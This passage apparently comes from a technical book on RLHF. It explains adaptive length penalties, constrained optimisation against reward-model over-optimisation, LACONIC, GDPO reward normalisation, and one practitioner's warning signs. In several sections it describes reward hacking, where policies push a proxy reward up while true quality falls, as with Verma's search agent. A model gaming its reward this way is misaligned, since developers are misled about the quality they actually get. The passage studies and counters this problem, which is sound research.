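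The main practical danger is that λ overshoots. If the average length stays at 300 tokens for ten updates because the policy changes slowly, λ climbs from 0.002 to 0.012. In the three-answer example, that is enough to make the poor, terse answer the most likely. A smaller η reduces the overshoot but keeps the average length above its target for longer.

Developers can also limit harm with a constraint. Safe RLHF, by Dai and colleagues, trains separate models to score helpfulness and safety, then maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this method more complex and unstable than ordinary RLHF, because training must adjust the policy and the multiplier that weights the constraint at the same time.

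*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the theory behind such methods guarantees the limit only on average over the policies produced during training. If the policy alternates between 100 and 300 tokens, it meets a target of 200 on average, but the policy that a developer finally releases may not. The paper instead keeps λ fixed and subtracts

λ max(0, average cost − limit)

which is zero whenever the policy respects the limit. In the three-answer example, with a limit of 116 tokens, any λ of 0.005 or more gives the same optimal policy, so the developer only needs a large enough value. The drawback is that the penalty's gradient switches abruptly between full strength and zero at the limit, which could make training jump back and forth.

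*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps the changing multiplier and modifies the updates to try to make the final policy converge, not only the average.

### Stopping each reward at its useful limit

Constraints can also limit over-optimisation when training combines several rewards. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the line matched the one a person had written, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic measures of language quality and variety as a proxy for true quality.

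They first found each reward's proxy point, the value above which true quality starts to fall, by training policies on one reward at a time without a KL penalty and plotting quality against that reward. They then accounted for the correlation between the two rewards by fitting a surface to the results of all the runs and locating the pair of values with the highest predicted quality. This pair differed from the two separate proxy points and led to better policies when used as the targets.

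The most successful method keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while requiring each reward to equal its proxy point. Each reward has a weight between −1 and 1, which rises if the reward is too low. If the reward passes its proxy point, the weight can become negative, and training then pushes the reward back down.

This method reached higher quality than PPO with fixed weights, and so did a version that required each reward only to reach its proxy point. Choosing the fixed weights and finding the proxy points took ten runs each. When training continued for three times as long, the constrained policy's quality was also more stable. A third version, which maximised both rewards subject to upper limits, did worse than the other two, probably because its training was less stable.

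The targets still had to be accurate. Lowering them by 10% made quality rise faster at first but level off sooner, and raising them by 10% brought back over-optimisation. To avoid the preliminary runs, Moskovitz and colleagues also tried a search that tested quality and adjusted the targets during training. It got strong results in a single run twice the usual length, though the range of workable targets was small enough that its starting guesses might already have been reasonable.

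These experiments used a small model, two rewards and no human judgements. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* later reimplemented the method with a language model as the reward model. The function that kept the weights between −1 and 1 made them react too slowly, so they stayed high after the policy had met its target. The researchers replaced this function with clipping.

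### LACONIC: a length budget for reasoning

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, apply a constraint to the length of mathematical reasoning. The developer chooses an average budget of B tokens, and each answer's reward becomes

r(x,y) − λ max(0, (|y| − B)/B)

Answers within the length budget receive no penalty. A version that also rewarded answers for using less than the budget quickly collapsed to extremely short, useless answers. Singhal and colleagues found that a fixed penalty on length can also stop training from converging.

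After each batch, the method adds η(ℓ̄/B − 1) to λ and keeps the result between zero and a ceiling of B/(L_max − B), where L_max is the maximum answer length. With B = 2,000 and L_max = 4,000, the ceiling is 1, so a correct answer of 3,000 tokens scores at least 0.5 and no correct answer scores below 0, the score of a short wrong answer.

The table gives average accuracy and length on four mathematics benchmarks. ThinkPrune is a method that shortens reasoning in stages.

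| Training | DeepScaleR-1.5B: accuracy, tokens | DeepSeek-1.5B: accuracy, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.1%, 5,176 | 46.7%, 9,940 |
| GRPO, no length term | 48.4%, 3,484 | 44.5%, 4,892 |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty | 47.2%, 3,277 | 43.6%, 4,382 |
| L1-Max | 45.4%, 2,231 | – |
| ThinkPrune | 49.7%, 2,819 | 43.9%, 3,015 |
| LACONIC | 50.3%, 2,462 | 44.6%, 2,914 |

LACONIC has the highest accuracy of the trained policies, though its lead over GRPO on DeepSeek-1.5B is negligible. Accuracy again falls more on hard problems than on average. On AIME 2024, it drops from 38.8% to 34.8% for the first model and from 30.0% to 24.2% for the second.

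Step sizes η between 0.001 and 0.01 gave similar results. The budget B mattered more, and reducing it from 2,000 to 1,000 lowered DeepScaleR's accuracy from 50.3% to 47.1%. A budget is easier to choose than λ because it corresponds to something concrete, such as the cost of running the model, but the developer still has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

In LACONIC, adapting λ does not change the advantages when all the answers to a prompt are correct or all are wrong, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels λ. This cancellation may help explain why the version that rewarded unused tokens collapsed.

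### Normalising each reward separately

When training uses several rewards, developers usually add them up and compute advantages from the total. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on training models to turn written music into programs, warns that a reward with a large spread can dominate the total whatever its intended weight.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) shows that adding rewards together before normalising them also discards information. Suppose a prompt has two answers, which are scored on two requirements worth one point each. In one group, the first answer meets neither requirement and the second meets one. In another group, the first answer again meets neither, but the second meets both. Subtracting the group mean and dividing by the sample standard deviation gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both groups, although the difference in score is twice as large in the second.

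Their method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward within the group before adding:

A = w₁(r₁ − μ₁)/s₁ + w₂(r₂ − μ₂)/s₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights, and μ and s are each reward's mean and standard deviation in the group. A second normalisation over the whole batch keeps the total at a stable size. In the example, the advantages stay at ±0.71 when the better answer meets one requirement and become ±1.41 when it meets both.

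Separate normalisation also gives the weights a more stable meaning. Doubling all the scores from one reward model no longer has any effect. In a group where only length differs, the length advantage stays proportional to its weight instead of the weight cancelling out. However, dividing by the standard deviation can still magnify trivial differences, as it does in ordinary GRPO.

On a tool-use benchmark, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO, compared with 30.2% with ordinary GRPO, and formatted 80.7% of its outputs correctly, compared with 76.3%. Skipping the division by the standard deviation, which helped in several earlier experiments, resulted in 29.3% accuracy here and no correctly formatted outputs. One likely reason is that the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so correctness dominated the sum.

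For mathematics, Liu, Dong and colleagues gave one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. In the gated version, only correct answers can earn the length point. The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME.

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, gated | 53.3% | 29.2% |
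| GDPO, gated | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Without the gate, changing the weights had little effect. Reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long AIME answers by at most 1.3 points under either method, and the share clearly rose only at 0.25. The length reward was so much easier to earn that policies maximised it at almost any weight. Once nearly every answer meets the limit, the length reward barely differs between answers, so its weight has little effect. With the gate, lowering the weight steadily relaxed the length limit, as a developer would expect. Changing when a reward applies can therefore matter more than tuning its coefficient.

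Verma tried four versions of a similar method on a search agent with five reward terms, and none beat a single gated reward. Verma explains that the terms rose and fell together, so their separate advantages partly cancelled. But one version crashed and another ran out of memory, so this is weak evidence against the general idea.

### One practitioner's warning signs

Verma's search agent also shows that a run can be failing while its training reward rises. Its reward added points for correct and well-supported answers, and subtracted points for expensive, repeated or malformed searches. By step 1,000 the training reward had risen to about 0.50, while accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected the length limit and doubled it, but training collapsed again. Verma eventually fixed the problem by giving the behavioural rewards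 only for correct answers.

The next table summarises some of the book's other advice.

| Sign | Suspected cause | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense or repetition appears while KL rises and the reward holds up | KL penalty too weak | β of at least 0.005, plus a repetition penalty |
| KL keeps rising over steps 100–300 while held-out scores fall | Policy drifting from the reference | β of at least 0.001 |
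| Answers get longer but no more accurate | Loss averages over all tokens, so long answers count for more | Average within each answer first, and cap length |
| An agent takes over 1.5 times its usual number of turns | Its strategy is breaking down, about 15 steps before the reward falls | Save a checkpoint and lower the learning rate |

These numbers come from one practitioner's projects, which used verifiable rewards and one or a few GPUs. Verma calls the threshold of 1.5 a rule of thumb. The minimum values of β do not apply everywhere, since the Olmo 3 and MiMo teams trained without a KL penalty and reported no instability.

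### What to measure

The most important measurement is quality on held-out prompts, judged by people or by a model not used in training. A "gold" reward model like the one Gao and colleagues used makes frequent checks practical, but it may share the proxy's biases. The test also has to be large enough, since at accuracy near 50% the margin of error is about 16 percentage points with 36 questions and still 4.4 points with 500. A developer who uses one set of prompts to choose the coefficients needs a second set to measure the result, because chance has usually inflated the winning setting's score on the first.

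Average length is not enough to check whether a length term is working. In one of the GRPO runs by Liu, Dong and colleagues, nearly all answers stayed within the limit throughout training, but after about 400 steps the longest answer in each batch grew sharply and accuracy began to fall. The KL divergence is useful for spotting sudden changes and comparing runs of the same method, but not for ranking different methods.

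Developers also need to record each reward and penalty separately, before multiplying it by its coefficient. A rising total can hide a fall in the term that matters most, as it did for Verma's search agent. When λ adapts, the total can change while the policy stays the same. If answers still average 300 tokens when λ rises from 0.002 to 0.003, the penalised reward drops by 0.3 points.
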